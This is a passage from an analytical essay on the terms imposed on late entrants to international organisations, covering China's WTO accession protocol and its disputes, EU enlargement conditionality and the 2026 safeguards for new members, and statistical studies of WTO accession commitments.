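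The investment clause goes further beyond ordinary WTO law. Members had negotiated for years without agreeing on general rules for foreign investment, and the WTO regulated investment measures only where they affected trade in goods, or in services that a member had agreed to open. China promised not to make approval of an investment depend on performance requirements of any kind or on whether a Chinese company already supplied the product.

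China agreed to let markets set nearly all prices. It also agreed to translate every trade law and regulation, including local ones, into English, French or Spanish within 90 days after it took effect. Qin thought the translation requirement was nearly impossible to meet, and within a year the US government reported that China had fallen behind.

A member of China's size would normally have had a trade policy review every four years. China instead had to provide information to 16 WTO bodies before each of its nine reviews. The United States had insisted on this procedure and by 2002 had 53 full-time staff working on China's compliance. The Chinese delegation did as little as the procedure's text allowed. It answered questions orally because the text did not clearly require written answers, and a senior delegate told Scott and Wilkinson that the delegation had used the ambiguities to limit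 its obligations. The first review ended in December 2002 without conclusions or recommendations.

The anti-dumping term has caused more argument than any other WTO-minus term. A company dumps a product when it sells it abroad for less than its normal value, which is usually the price at home. If this hurts producers in the importing country, that country may charge an extra duty to close the gap. A Chinese factory that sells a chair for $40 both at home and abroad is not dumping by the usual comparison. But under section 15, if Chinese producers could not clearly show that market conditions prevailed in their industry, investigators could instead use the price of a similar chair in another country. If that price was $60, the factory would be dumping by $20 and could face a duty of 50 per cent.

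The safeguard in section 16 let a member restrict imports from China if it found that they were rising rapidly and were a significant cause of material injury, or the threat of it, to its own producers. The member did not have to find unfair pricing. An ordinary WTO safeguard requires serious injury, a higher standard, and normally has to cover imports from every country. If one member's restrictions diverted Chinese goods to a second member's market, the second could restrict them too. A separate safeguard for textiles ran until the end of 2008.

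China's tariff bindings were also low for a developing country. Scott and Wilkinson give these average ceilings, in per cent, from the WTO's 2010 tariff profiles:

| Member | Farm products | Other goods |
|---|---|---|
| China | 15.7 | 9.2 |
| Brazil | 35.4 | 30.7 |
| India | 113.1 | 34.4 |

India, a founding member of GATT, has an average tariff ceiling on farm products about seven times China's. Brazil, also a founding member, has an average ceiling on other goods more than three times China's. China also has almost no room to raise its tariffs, since its ceilings averaged about 10 per cent overall when the tariffs it applied averaged 9.6 per cent. It gave up export subsidies for farm products as well, which some rich members could still use at the time.

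### Tyres, raw materials and rare earths

In April 2009 an American union asked for protection from Chinese tyres under the US law that put section 16 into effect. The US International Trade Commission found market disruption, and in September President Obama imposed extra duties of 35 per cent in the first year, 30 in the second and 25 in the third, according to the WTO's summary. China complained to the WTO three days after the announcement. A panel rejected all its claims, and the Appellate Body, which hears appeals, upheld the panel in September 2011, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Chinese Tire Imports* (2012). By then the duties had been in force for about two of their three years.

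The Office of the US Trade Representative called the result a "tremendous victory" for American workers and manufacturers, but Charnovitz and Hoekman describe the duties as economically counterproductive. Section 16 gave members a right to discriminate against China, but using it did not necessarily benefit them.

The disputes over export duties had more lasting consequences. In 2006 China began taxing exports of various raw materials and energy-intensive products, citing environmental protection. The United States, the European Union and Mexico complained about duties on forms of bauxite, coke, fluorspar, magnesium, manganese, silicon metal and zinc. None of these was on the list of 84 products. China also had a 20 per cent duty on yellow phosphorus, but the panel found no breach because yellow phosphorus was on the list and the duty was within its ceiling.

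China defended some of the duties under the general exceptions in GATT's Article XX. These let a member depart from GATT's rules for certain purposes, including protecting health and conserving exhaustible resources, if it meets strict conditions. In January 2012, the WTO's Appellate Body ruled that China could not use the exceptions to justify breaking this promise, citing the wording of the protocol.

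China had relied partly on an earlier dispute about imported publications and audiovisual products, in which the Appellate Body had let it invoke the exception for public morals. But the promise in that dispute, in section 5.1, opens with the words "Without prejudice to China's right to regulate trade". The promise on export duties, in section 11.3, has no such opening. It contains only two exceptions: the list of 84 products and GATT's Article VIII, which concerns fees for services and does not cover export duties. Unlike the two paragraphs before it, section 11.3 does not refer to GATT as a whole.

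China also pointed to the phrase "exceptional circumstances" in a note to the list. The Appellate Body read this as allowing China only to raise duties on the 84 products up to their ceilings. Finally, China argued that it had an inherent right, like any state, to regulate trade in the interests of conservation and public health. The European Union answered that China had exercised that right when it negotiated its terms of entry. The Appellate Body saw no basis for applying Article XX to a promise that did not mention it. It reasoned that because the duty to abolish export taxes came from the protocol alone, the negotiators would have written in the exceptions if they had meant China to have them.

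A member that has made no such promise can therefore tax its magnesium exports for any reason, while China can't tax them even for a reason that GATT accepts as legitimate. According to Third World Network, the panel acknowledged that China's position on export duties differed from that of most other members. China would have lost this case even if it had been allowed to use the exceptions, because the panel also found that it had failed to show that its duties met their conditions, and China did not appeal that finding.

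Bronckers and Maskus (2014) call it "deplorable" to assume that a state can sign away its right to pursue public policies that WTO members generally accept. Au (2013), in *Reconciling WTO General Exceptions with China's Accession Protocol*, argues that the exceptions should cover accession commitments, partly because this would balance the obligations of existing members against the expectations of new ones. The complainants correctly replied that China could still protect health and resources by means other than export duties, but this does not explain why only some members should have to do without a particular means.

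The ruling also assumes that the negotiators made each omission deliberately. Qin had warned in 2003 that rules negotiated for a single applicant would contain gaps that judges would later have to fill. Qin had also asked whether the general exceptions applied to China's investment promises, which the text does not specify either.

The same issue arose again in a dispute over tungsten, molybdenum and rare earths (a group of 17 elements with useful magnetic and other properties). The United States, the European Union and Japan challenged China's export duties and quotas on these materials, and China asked the panel to depart from the 2012 ruling, as ASIL's *WTO Law and the Right to Regulate* explains. The panel declined in March 2014, although one panellist wrote separately that the exceptions should be available, according to Third World Network.

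GATT restricts export quotas for all members, so China could invoke GATT's exceptions to defend its quotas. It argued that they conserved a limited resource, but the panel examined this defence and rejected it. China had no right to the defence for its export duties. The Appellate Body upheld the panel on all significant claims in August 2014, according to USTR's *Measures Related to the Exportation of Rare Earths, Tungsten and Molybdenum*. China had presented the duties as a health measure rather than a conservation measure. Bond and Trachtman think it did so because the conservation exception requires matching restrictions at home, which China did not have for the duties.

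### An expiry date that did not settle the matter

Section 15(a)(ii), which let investigators disregard Chinese prices when producers could not show that they operated under market conditions, expired on 11 December 2016. The next day, China began a case against the European Union's method for calculating dumping, according to USTR's *European Union*. China also filed a complaint against the United States but did not pursue it.

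The parties disagreed about what had expired. China's reading was that members could no longer disregard Chinese prices and had to treat China like any other member. This reading gives the deadline a clear purpose, but the protocol ends only one subparagraph. The opening sentence of section 15(a) has no end date and still mentions a method "not based on a strict comparison" with Chinese prices. A member could argue that this sentence still had a purpose, which was to let it use such a method, or at least ask whether market conditions prevailed.

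No panel ever ruled on China's challenge to the European Union's anti-dumping method. In May 2019, after two years of proceedings, China asked for a suspension and the panel agreed, as Miles (2019) reported for Reuters. The European Union had already replaced the method by then. Agence Europe's *Beijing does not wish to conclude its dispute against previous EU anti-dumping methodology* described the suspension as something like a partial victory for the Union. Under the WTO's rules, a panel's authority lapses after 12 months of suspension.

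A government that accepts a burden for 15 years may still bear it afterwards, depending on how the terms are worded. The safeguard ended on time because under section 16 its application stops after 12 years. Section 15 ends only one part of a longer provision, and the members that benefited from the provision had a strong incentive to argue that the rest still had some effect.

### Has the WTO got two classes of member?

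Qin argues that it has, at least in China's case. The WTO already had lighter rules for developing countries and optional agreements that bind only their signatories, but those are open to any state that meets the criteria or chooses to sign. The special rules in China's protocol bind only China. The members gave no reason for these rules anywhere in the protocol or the working party's report, which together run to hundreds of pages.

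Qin tries to explain the promises China made to join the WTO. The promises about market prices make some sense, because WTO rules assume a market economy and China was still leaving central planning. The promises about courts and transparency are harder to defend, since other developing countries and former planned economies had similar problems. The investment promises had nothing to do with making existing rules work, and Qin attributes them to the interests of members with large investments in China.

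*The WTO-Plus Obligations*, a chapter in a book the WTO published, denies that such terms create two classes of members. It argues that obligations differ because each accession is handled case by case, and that WTO law evolves, so new members can't expect the terms earlier members got. It also argues that members set the obligations without discrimination, and that the extra commitments fill gaps in the rules and strengthen the system.

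The case-by-case argument is accurate as a description, and it counts against the idea that all latecomers form a single lower class. But the original members of the WTO accepted the common rules, and only later entrants had to negotiate individual additions. The argument from evolution would be stronger if the older members had since taken on the same duties. The working party on China's accession recorded that the commitments were China's alone and would not affect other members' obligations.

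Whether the terms are discriminatory depends on the comparison. China owes its extra obligations to every member equally, so it does not discriminate among members by meeting them, but it owes more than they owe in return. Sections 15 and 16 go further by letting other members treat Chinese goods worse than the same goods from elsewhere. On the legal texts alone, Qin has the stronger argument, but that doesn't mean China made a bad bargain.

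### What China got for it

Membership gave China secure access to its main export markets. Before China joined, the United States had to renew its normal tariff treatment of Chinese goods every year. China also gained the right to bring disputes, and it started three of the 14 new cases in 2009. It was the world's sixth largest trading nation in 2001 and is now the largest exporter of goods. Its market reforms had begun two decades before it joined, so membership can't account for all of its growth after 2001.

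President Clinton told Americans that China was making "one-way concessions" while the United States made no new market access commitments. He was trying to win support for the deal and had reason to stress how little the United States was giving up, but his description of the tariff commitments was broadly right. Critics in China compared the terms to the unequal treaties that Britain had forced on the country in the nineteenth century.

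Some of China's leaders wanted demanding terms. Premier Zhu Rongji and other reformers hoped that WTO membership would help them overhaul state-owned companies and attract foreign investment, according to Scott and Wilkinson, while more conservative officials feared foreign influence. This fits the theory that governments join partly to bind their successors. The theory explains the promises on prices and state companies much better than the safeguard or section 15, which made it easier to keep Chinese goods out but did nothing to reform China.

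The WTO-plus and WTO-minus terms also help explain why China conceded so much even though its market was so attractive. In the bargaining model of the previous section, incumbents that gain more from a newcomer's entry accept a smaller concession. But China's entry was expected to benefit foreign exporters and investors and hurt manufacturers that would compete with Chinese goods. The WTO-plus obligations increased the gains for exporters and investors, while the WTO-minus terms limited the manufacturers' losses.

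### Influence after joining

At the 2001 Doha conference, which began a new round of trade talks, China's delegates watched small groups of powerful members wear down the rest in very long meetings, so they initially refused invitations to such meetings. They changed their minds after other developing countries asked China to attend to give them more weight there. Scott and Wilkinson concluded in 2011 that the core negotiating group could no longer exclude China.

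China also proposed that "recently acceded members", a new category for late entrants, should make smaller tariff cuts than others, and make them later and more slowly. The proposal found little support. By 2011 the draft agreement on industrial goods offered China only three extra years to phase in the same cuts as other developing countries. China had a fair case. Other members had demanded such low tariff ceilings from it in 2001 that it had little left to offer, and cutting them further would have lowered its actual tariffs at once. Brazil and India could have cut their ceilings a long way without lowering the tariffs they charged.

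The talks came closest to agreement in July 2008 and then failed, mainly because the United States and India disagreed about protecting farmers from import surges. American officials blamed China as well as India, but delegates told Scott and Wilkinson that China had tried to broker a compromise and had said it would accept whatever the other two agreed. China also belonged to a core group of five developing countries that met weekly, and much of the group's wording went into the draft agreements. But the members never concluded the full package, so China's influence on the drafts did not result in law.

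In September 2025 Premier Li Qiang announced that China would not seek new special and differential treatment, the lighter obligations available to developing countries, in current or future WTO negotiations. China still calls itself a developing country and did not renounce the treatment it already had. The decision addressed a long-standing American complaint but did not change any member's obligations. China probably gave up less than India would have by making the same decision, because existing members had already denied China much of this treatment in 2001.

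China has not had its terms of entry rewritten. In December 2026, almost 25 years after it joined, it is still bound by its promises on export duties, investment and judicial review, and importing members can still measure its subsidies against foreign prices. China is the world's largest exporter and has a place in the inner group of negotiators, but members that benefit from the protocol would have to agree to amend it.

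### Late arrival, size or economic system

China's case shows that WTO members can impose almost any term on an applicant, that they will sometimes use this freedom, and that panels will enforce the result even where it leaves the newcomer without defences that other members have. But one case is not enough to tell how much of what China had to accept was due to joining late.

Taiwan joined within weeks of China, after members approved both sets of terms at the same conference. About 26 members had asked it for bilateral deals. Like China, it made some WTO-plus promises, for instance on government procurement, but it got the standard two-page protocol, with nothing like sections 15 and 16 of China's. Ten former planned economies had also joined by then without such terms. So neither a late application nor a communist past was sufficient to produce a protocol like China's. China combined both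 with enormous size, a large state sector and very competitive exports, and a single case isn't enough to separate these causes.

A small applicant could face easier or harder terms than China did. Incumbents have less to fear from a small country's exports and less to gain from its market, so they may demand less. But a small country also has less to bargain with, so it will find any demands harder to refuse.

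## What the European Union requires of candidate states

Any European state that respects the Union's values may apply to join it, under Article 49 of the Treaty on European Union. In June 1993 the leaders of the twelve members, meeting in Copenhagen, set out what an applicant must achieve before joining. It needs stable institutions that guarantee democracy, the rule of law, human rights and the protection of minorities. It also needs a market economy that can withstand competition inside the Union, and it must be able to take on the obligations of membership. The leaders added that the Union had to be able to absorb new members, a condition largely outside candidates' control.

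The Copenhagen criteria require candidates to show that they protect their minorities, a test no founding member had to pass. France has never signed the Council of Europe's convention on national minorities, and Belgium and Greece have signed but not ratified it. In this respect the criteria resemble a WTO-plus obligation, a commitment that a new WTO member must make beyond what the WTO agreements require of existing members.

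### From application to treaty

Once the members agree to open talks, the European Commission, the Union's executive, begins screening. Its officials go through the acquis subject by subject with the candidate's officials and identify where the candidate's laws fall short. By 2004 the acquis ran to roughly 80,000 pages. The Union now divides it into 35 chapters, 33 of which contain rules a candidate must adopt. Albania provisionally closed the chapter on enterprise and industrial policy in October 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Enlargement* (2026). The closure is provisional because the members can reopen a chapter until the whole negotiation ends.

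The talks rarely concern the content of the rules, because rewriting a directive to suit an applicant would change the law for every existing member. A candidate can ask for more time to comply instead. Poland, for instance, had until the end of 2015 to meet the Union's standard for treating urban waste water. Permanent exceptions are rare and usually small. Sweden, which joined in 1995, may still sell snus, a moist oral tobacco that the Union bans elsewhere, and Malta may restrict purchases of second homes by other Europeans.

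Every member can block each important step. If the members open and close 33 chapters one at a time, each government has at least 66 opportunities to object. Since 2020 the Union has opened chapters in six groups, called clusters, which reduces the number to 39. That figure excludes decisions on interim targets and vetoes over the accession treaty.

A candidate can't negotiate the EU's common rules down, but a single member can use its veto to add demands that have nothing to do with them. Slovenia held up Croatia's talks for most of 2009 over a sea border. Greece objected for years to the name of the Republic of Macedonia, which became North Macedonia in 2019. Bulgaria then blocked the start of the country's talks in a dispute over history and language, and the compromise of 2022 required North Macedonia to mention Bulgarians in its constitution.

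In October 2026 the Commission suggested letting a qualified majority of members open negotiating clusters and take other intermediate steps, according to The Brussels Times' *EU sets framework for expansion, hints at tougher safeguards for new members* (2026). This would make it harder for a single member to extract concessions during the talks, but each member would keep its veto over the final treaty.

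### The terms of 2004

Ten states joined on 1 May 2004: Cyprus, the Czech Republic, Estonia, Hungary, Latvia, Lithuania, Malta, Poland, Slovakia and Slovenia. They had to apply almost all of the acquis at once, but some of the benefits came later.

In 2004 the Union paid farmers in the new member states 25 per cent of the old members' rate of direct payments. The share rose to 30 per cent in 2005, 35 per cent in 2006 and 40 per cent in 2007, then by ten percentage points a year until it reached 100 per cent in 2013. A farm that would have received €10,000 a year at the full rate therefore got €48,000 from the Union over the first nine years instead of €90,000. The new members' governments could add up to 30 percentage points, largely at their own expense. These states contributed to the Union's budget in full from the first day, although some received temporary compensation.

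Each existing member could also restrict access to its labour market for workers from the eight central and eastern European entrants. It could do so for two years, extend the limits for three more, and keep them for a final two if its labour market faced serious disturbance. Britain, Ireland and Sweden opened their labour markets immediately. Germany and Austria kept limits for the full seven years, until the end of April 2011.

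The entrants did much better on votes. Under the weights that applied from November 2004, they held 84 of the 321 votes in the Council, where national ministers adopt laws, or 26 per cent of the votes for about 16 per cent of the population. Poland, with 38 million people, had 27 votes, while Germany, with 82 million, had 29. It took 90 votes to block a qualified-majority decision, so the ten needed six more, and Denmark's seven would have been enough. Where the treaties required unanimity, each entrant had a veto from the day it joined.

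The old members had set most of these weights in the Treaty of Nice before any of the ten could vote, but the candidates won one correction. The original plan would have given Hungary and the Czech Republic 20 seats each in the European Parliament, and Belgium, Greece and Portugal, with similar populations, 22 each. The final treaty gave all five countries 24.

### Why the applicants accepted

*National Interests, State Power, and EU Enlargement* (Moravcsik and Vachudova 2003) attributes the terms to the applicants' greater need for a deal. They expected to gain far more than the incumbents did, so they had more to lose if the talks failed. *The Costs and Benefits of Eastern Enlargement* (Baldwin, Francois and Portes 1997) had estimated that enlargement would raise real income in the old members by about 0.2 per cent. In the entrants it would rise by 1.5 per cent on cautious assumptions,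 and by almost 19 per cent if membership made investors regard them as much safer. In the bargaining model described earlier, a newcomer makes a large concession when it has much to gain and the incumbents have little.

Moravcsik and Vachudova expected the poor terms to be temporary, because the new members would use their votes to bargain for better ones, as Britain and other earlier entrants had done. Even a government that cared little about voting rights for their own sake therefore had reason to value them above a few years of farm payments.

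Unequal need doesn't fully explain why the old members agreed to enlarge. Some of them may have lost even though the average gain was 0.2 per cent, and any one of those could have refused. Frank Schimmelfennig (2001), in *The Community Trap*, argued that governments with doubts had for decades described the Union as a community of all European democracies, so they could not reject new democracies without embarrassment.

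Thomas Plümper and Christina Schneider (2007) offer a more material explanation in *Discriminatory European Union Membership and the Redistribution of Enlargement Gains*. If entry is worth 10 to an applicant and a combined 5 to most incumbents, but one incumbent loses 2, the total gain is 13, yet the losing incumbent will veto the enlargement. If the applicant gives up rights worth 3 to that incumbent, the incumbent gains 1 overall and the applicant still gains 7. Plümper and Schneider argue that temporary discrimination against new members compensates incumbents that would otherwise lose, and they found it more likely where enlargement caused sharper conflict over who would gain and lose.

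The limits on workers fit this argument well. Germany and Austria, which bordered the entrants and expected many of the migrants, kept the limits longest. The argument also explains why the worse terms could expire. A newcomer can accept seven years of them in return for permanent membership, and a government facing nervous voters may care mainly about those years. But Schimmelfennig's explanation may still be needed for members that got no special protection and had little to gain.

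### When conditionality works

*Governance by Conditionality* (Schimmelfennig and Sedelmeier 2004) examines when candidates change their laws to meet the Union's demands. In its external incentives model, a government adopts a rule if the reward it expects is greater than the political cost at home. Adoption is more likely when the demand is clear, the reward is large and the wait is short. The government must also believe that it will get the reward if, and only if, it complies.

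A simple formula captures the main part of this. If R is the value of the reward, C the domestic cost, a the chance of getting the reward after complying and b the chance of getting it anyway, the government complies when

(a − b) × R > C

Suppose a government values membership at 10 and avoiding the Union's conditions at 5. If it thinks it has a 90 per cent chance of admission if it complies and a 10 per cent chance if it doesn't, its expected gain from complying is 8. That is more than 5, so it complies. If it doubts the Union's promise and puts its chance after complying at only 50 per cent, the expected gain falls to 4 and it does nothing. It also does nothing if it thinks the Union will probably admit it anyway, because raising its chance from 60 to 90 per cent brings an expected gain of only 3.

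The evidence came from comparisons between countries and policy areas, many of them in *The Europeanization of Central and Eastern Europe*, a 2005 volume edited by Schimmelfennig and Sedelmeier. Slovakia is the clearest case. Its prime minister in the mid-1990s, Vladimír Mečiar, ignored repeated warnings about the treatment of the opposition and the Hungarian minority. In December 1997 the Union left Slovakia out of the first group of central European states to begin membership talks. Mečiar lost power after the election of September 1998. The new government passed a law on minority languages in 1999 and began talks in early 2000, and Slovakia joined with the first group in 2004.

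The Union offered Slovakia much the same reward before and after the election, but the political risk of complying changed. Treating opponents fairly threatened the Mečiar government's hold on power, while the next government could comply and stay in office. Latvia's governments faced a risk somewhere between the two. They resisted easing the citizenship rules for the country's large Russian-speaking minority, but eased them in 1998 under pressure from the Union and other European organisations.

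Countries differed less on ordinary legislation. Candidates adopted European rules unevenly in the early 1990s and then very quickly once membership became a realistic prospect. Domestic opposition could delay a law but seldom stopped it. The prospect of membership explains this timing better than the main rival explanations, which are that governments came to believe in the rules or copied them to solve problems at home.

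These comparisons can't fully separate the Union's influence from the candidates' own wishes. The governments keenest on reform also tended to have the best prospects of joining, and Poland and Hungary had chosen democracy before anyone offered them membership. Slovakia's voters may have had other reasons to remove Mečiar. The model is most convincing where a government disliked a demand and met it anyway, as Latvia's did.

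### After the reward

Once a state has joined, it has the reward whether or not it continues to comply. In the formula, a and b are both 1, so the expected gain from compliance is zero. Unless the Union has some other penalty, a government can be expected to keep only the rules that suit it.

Compliance with European law did not generally collapse after the eight central and eastern European states joined. *After Conditionality* (Sedelmeier 2008) found that in their first four years they had a better record on infringements than almost all the older members. Infringement figures miss rules that a state has on paper but doesn't enforce, and *Three Worlds of Compliance or Four?* (Falkner and Treib 2008) found many such cases among new members. States still have an incentive to comply after conditionality ends, because the Commission can take any member to the Court of Justice, which can impose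 fines.

The Union had much less power over democracy and the rule of law. In Hungary, Viktor Orbán's party won two thirds of the seats in parliament in 2010, wrote a new constitution the next year and lowered the retirement age of judges from 70 to 62, which removed many of them at once. In 2019 Freedom House, an American organisation that rates civil and political liberties, classed Hungary as "partly free", the first EU member to receive that rating. In Poland, a government elected in 2015 took control of the constitutional court and then of the body that appoints judges.

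Under Article 7 of the treaty, the Union can suspend the voting rights of a member that seriously and persistently violates its values, but only if all the other members first agree that the violation exists. The Commission began this procedure against Poland in 2017, and the European Parliament began it against Hungary in 2018. Each government promised to protect the other, so neither was likely to lose its voting rights. A candidate with the same record would have been easier to keep out, because admission requires every member's approval.

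Withholding money worked better. In December 2022 the members froze €6.3 billion for Hungary under a new rule that protects the Union's budget, and the Commission held back other funds from Hungary and Poland. Poland got access to up to €137 billion in early 2024, after voters replaced the government and the new one promised to restore the independence of the courts.

Hungary showed how much power a late member can have. It has about 2 per cent of the Union's population, but in December 2023 it could have vetoed the opening of membership talks with Ukraine. The day before the summit, the Commission released about €10 billion to Hungary, saying that court reforms justified the payment. Prime Minister Viktor Orbán then left the room so that the other 26 leaders could approve the talks, but he blocked €50 billion in aid to Ukraine until the following February. The veto gave Hungary influence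 over the Union's decisions but did not let it rewrite the Union's rules. Greece had used the same veto against Macedonia, so this influence did not come from joining late. Hungary had it because it joined in 2004 with full rights, even though it accepted reduced payments.

Schimmelfennig and Sedelmeier returned to their model in *The Europeanization of Eastern Europe* (2020) and concluded that it still worked reasonably well. Backsliding occurred where the Union had no credible sanction. In the western Balkans, where candidates faced high domestic costs and doubted they would be admitted, conditionality had achieved less than before 2004.

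### The candidates in 2026

Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 made the members keener on enlargement, because they came to see it as a security matter. Montenegro is the furthest ahead and hopes to join by 2028, according to European Western Balkans (2026). In October, the Union's leaders noted that Montenegro intended to close all its remaining negotiating chapters soon, according to Europa Press' *Los líderes europeos defienden reformar la UE para prepararla a su ampliación* (2026). Albania wants to finish its talks in 2027. The European institutions have called it realistic for up to "two or three" new members to join during their current mandate, according to *Thinking Enlarged* (2026), a set of papers from the European Policy Centre, a think tank in Brussels.

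Ukraine and Moldova are some way behind. Both applied within days of the invasion and opened talks in June 2024, but Hungary then held up Ukraine's progress. In October 2026 the two countries were nine chapters short of the final stage, according to The New Union Post's *European Council left EU enlargement without a real strategy* (2026).

Ukraine may be offered a harsher version of the terms given to the states that joined in 2004. It has more farmland than any member, and the Commission has proposed arrangements that would "significantly limit" its farm support and its market access for sensitive farm products. Polish farmers got smaller payments at first but could sell freely to the rest of the Union. Limiting market access would reduce one of the main benefits of joining, though it might reassure farmers in neighbouring members whose governments could otherwise veto Ukraine's entry.

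### Joining without a secure vote

The members' bigger worry is how newcomers might use a veto. The European Commission (2026) has told the European Parliament that unanimity will be even harder to reach in a larger Union. If each member independently had a 2 per cent chance of objecting to a proposal, a Union of 15 would agree 74 per cent of the time, one of 27 would agree 58 per cent, and one of 35 would agree 49 per cent. Real objections aren't independent, but each added veto makes agreement less likely unless the newcomer objects only when an existing member does.

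Existing members could solve this by giving up some of their vetoes. The treaties already allow them to move certain decisions to majority voting, but every member would have to agree. Restricting the newcomers is easier because candidates have no vote. Two think tanks published a plan for accession in stages in 2021 and revised it in 2023. It would have let new members vote but denied them a veto for a transitional period.

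In June 2026 Germany, France, Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg took up a similar idea, calling for a discussion of "temporary, transitional restrictions on the voting rights of new member states", as translated in Alfapress' *EU prepares for enlargement, analysis by REL*. The restrictions would apply especially to foreign policy, the long-term budget, further enlargement and other matters that require unanimity. All five countries helped found the Union's predecessor, and their paper did not propose that they give up the same vetoes.

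Marta Kos, the enlargement commissioner, said in February that the next accession treaties should contain safeguards that would "bite hard" if a new member weakened the rule of law (European Western Balkans, *Safeguards against backsliding*, 2026). Member states could invoke the 2004 treaty's safeguards only during the first three years, and those safeguards did not affect votes in the Council. In its October package, the Commission proposed longer safeguards and, in the most serious cases, suspension of a new member's Council votes. The package is not legally binding, so the outcome depends on the member states (The New Union Post, *What is (and is not) in the pre-enlargement policy reviews*, 2026).

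In the autumn, Ireland, which was chairing the Council, proposed shortening a planned probation period for new members from 15 years to 10, with a possible extension of five, according to Euronews' *EU countries weigh shorter probation period for newcomers* (2026). Member states still disagreed about suspending voting rights and how to trigger the measures. Three days later, their ambassadors broadly backed the ten-year period, including the option to suspend voting rights, as a basis for Montenegro's treaty, according to Euronews' *Montenegro faces 10-year probation period after joining EU* (2026). On 7 December, member states were close to a final deal, according to Euronews' *EU nears deal on 'anti-Orbán' safeguards for future members* (2026).

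Montenegro can bargain over parts of the other chapters but not over the safeguards, as Euronews' *EU candidates will not have a say on anti-Orbán safeguards* (2026) reported. It could refuse to sign the treaty, but it would then remain outside the EU.

Under the version of the plan that the ambassadors backed in November, a new member would have its vote and its veto from the start and could lose them only for serious breaches. A government that respected its courts and its press could still block a budget. Some descriptions make the plan sound more drastic. Kyiv Post, for example, wrote of clauses that would effectively deprive new members of their vetoes for more than 15 years. The five states' proposal would limit the influence of every newcomer, whereas the safeguards would limit only that of members that commit serious breaches. But a small state that knows the others can suspend its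 vote may use it more cautiously, even if the formal grounds for suspension have nothing to do with voting.

The safeguards would restore some of the incentive that disappears on accession, because a new member would again have something to lose by breaking its promises. Ten years may well be too short, however. If the 2004 treaty had included the same clause, it would have run until the spring of 2014. It would have covered Orbán's new constitution of 2011 but not Poland's court reforms, which began in late 2015, unless the members had already used the five-year extension. Hungary obstructed aid to Ukraine more than 19 years after joining, when even an extended clause would have expired.

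The clause also would not apply to existing members. Hungary, whose conduct inspired it, remains subject only to Article 7. Orbán has since left office, but according to a headline carried with Euronews' *L'UE sur le point de s'entendre sur un mécanisme de suspension* (2026), the procedure that the European Parliament began in 2018 was still open in December 2026, when Socialist members blocked an attempt to end it.

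## Statistical studies of who pays more for WTO entry

Several researchers have compared many WTO entrants to separate causes that were mixed together in China's case. They agree fairly well on which states concede more. It is harder to establish whether conceding more harms a state, and the main estimates in favour of strict terms have a serious weakness.

### Valuable markets concede more

Pelc (2011), in *Why Do Some Countries Get Better WTO Accession Terms Than Others?*, examined how far 18 recent entrants had to liberalise trade in individual products, using categories narrow enough to separate roasted coffee from unroasted. After controlling for how much each entrant had protected the product before accession, and for many features of the country, Pelc found that entrants had to concede more where they had more valuable market access to offer.

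A large market gives a country leverage in an ordinary round of trade talks, but has the opposite effect when the country applies to join the WTO. In an ordinary round, a government with many car buyers can offer to cut its tariff on cars if its partner cuts one on textiles. An applicant can't make that trade because only its own tariffs are open to negotiation, so a valuable market mainly gives existing members a reason to make demands. Pelc calls this a suspension of reciprocity and argues that the existing members' exporters determine the terms.

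Suppose an applicant imports $1 billion of tractors and $10 million of umbrellas a year, and charges a 20 per cent tariff on both. Halving the tariff would save up to $100 million a year in duties on tractors but only $1 million on umbrellas. Tractor makers have a good reason to lobby their governments before the talks, while umbrella makers may not bother, so the applicant could easily end up with a low tariff ceiling on tractors and a high one on umbrellas.

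Pelc's result is consistent with the bargaining model. In that model, incumbents that gain more from an applicant's entry ask for less, but "gain" means only what they get before any concession. Even an applicant with a large market would give their exporters little if it kept its tariffs high, because exporters benefit from that market mainly through the concessions.

The pattern has another possible explanation. A country that buys much of the world's supply of a good can push down the price foreigners receive by taxing imports, so foreigners bear part of its tariff. Governments sign trade agreements to stop one another from doing this, according to the terms-of-trade theory, one of two theories of trade negotiation that Bagwell and Staiger (2006) compare in *What Do Trade Negotiators Negotiate About?* The theory also predicts larger tariff cuts by important buyers, even if no exporter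 lobbies for them.

Pelc also found that middle-income countries got the strictest terms. Members showed some restraint towards the poorest applicants, and the richest had the most skilled negotiators. The income result is less certain than the one about valuable markets, because the many product-level observations come from only 18 countries, and a few unusual countries could produce much of the pattern.

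Some members have more reason than others to make demands. Neumayer (2013), in *Strategic delaying and concessions extraction in accession negotiations*, studied which members had chosen to sit on working parties since 1968, and argues that they join when the applicant's entry would strongly affect their own trade. These include members whose trade with the applicant is large relative to their income, unless the two already have a preferential trade agreement, and members that sell similar products in the same foreign markets. These competitors may want delay more than concessions, since each year of delay keeps the applicant's exporters at a disadvantage.

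Neumayer's study measures whether members sat on the working party, not concessions, so it can't show what they did there. *Committing to Grow*, an International Monetary Fund (IMF) working paper by Brotto, Jakubik and colleagues (2024), reports that Australia, Canada, the European Union, Japan and the United States have sat on every working party. Because their participation doesn't vary, Neumayer's study also reveals little about these members, which matter most.

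### How the price rose

The WTO's 2015 guide *WTO Accessions* compares the commitments of new and original members. Members that joined after 1995 had tariff ceilings on 99.9 per cent of products, against an average of 74 per cent for original members, and their ceilings averaged 13.8 per cent, against 45.5 per cent. They had also made commitments in more than 100 categories of services on average, about twice as many as the original members. These averages exaggerate the effect of joining late, because about half of the original members had entered GATT as former colonies, without tariff talks.

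The terms also became stricter within the WTO period. Jones (2009), in *The political economy of WTO accession*, found that as the number of completed accessions grew, talks took longer and new members accepted more commitments on rules and lower tariff ceilings. Jones suggests that incumbents learned from each accession how to bargain for more in the next. The WTO's general rules changed little in these years, so growth in the rules does not explain the trend well.

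The finding that later entrants had longer talks is partly an artefact, because many entrants applied in the 1990s. If two states apply in 1995 and one joins in 1998 and the other in 2015, the later entrant must have had longer talks, even if members treated both alike. *Joining the WTO* (Jones and Gai, 2013) partly avoids this problem by including unfinished negotiations and estimating an applicant's chance of joining in any given month. The number of accessions already completed still mattered, but so did the effectiveness of the applicant's government. Some slow entrants may have lacked the officials to answer questions and draft laws.

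Brotto and colleagues give figures for 32 entrants, 12 of which had joined by the end of 2000:

| Average per entrant | Joined 1996–2000 | Joined 2001–2016 |
|---|---|---|
| Questions answered | 554 | 1,379 |
| Working party meetings | 7 | 11 |
| Trade-related laws enacted | 68 | 185 |
| Specific commitments | 25 | 51 |

A few large or difficult cases account for much of the increase in commitments. Russia made 163, Kazakhstan 118 and China 82. The median, which such cases barely affect, rose only from 26 to 37. Laos made 26 commitments when it joined in 2013, as many as Bulgaria in 1996, and Yemen made 28 in 2014. The number of commitments seems to have risen for most applicants but hardly at all for the poorest, which fits Pelc's finding that members demand less of them.

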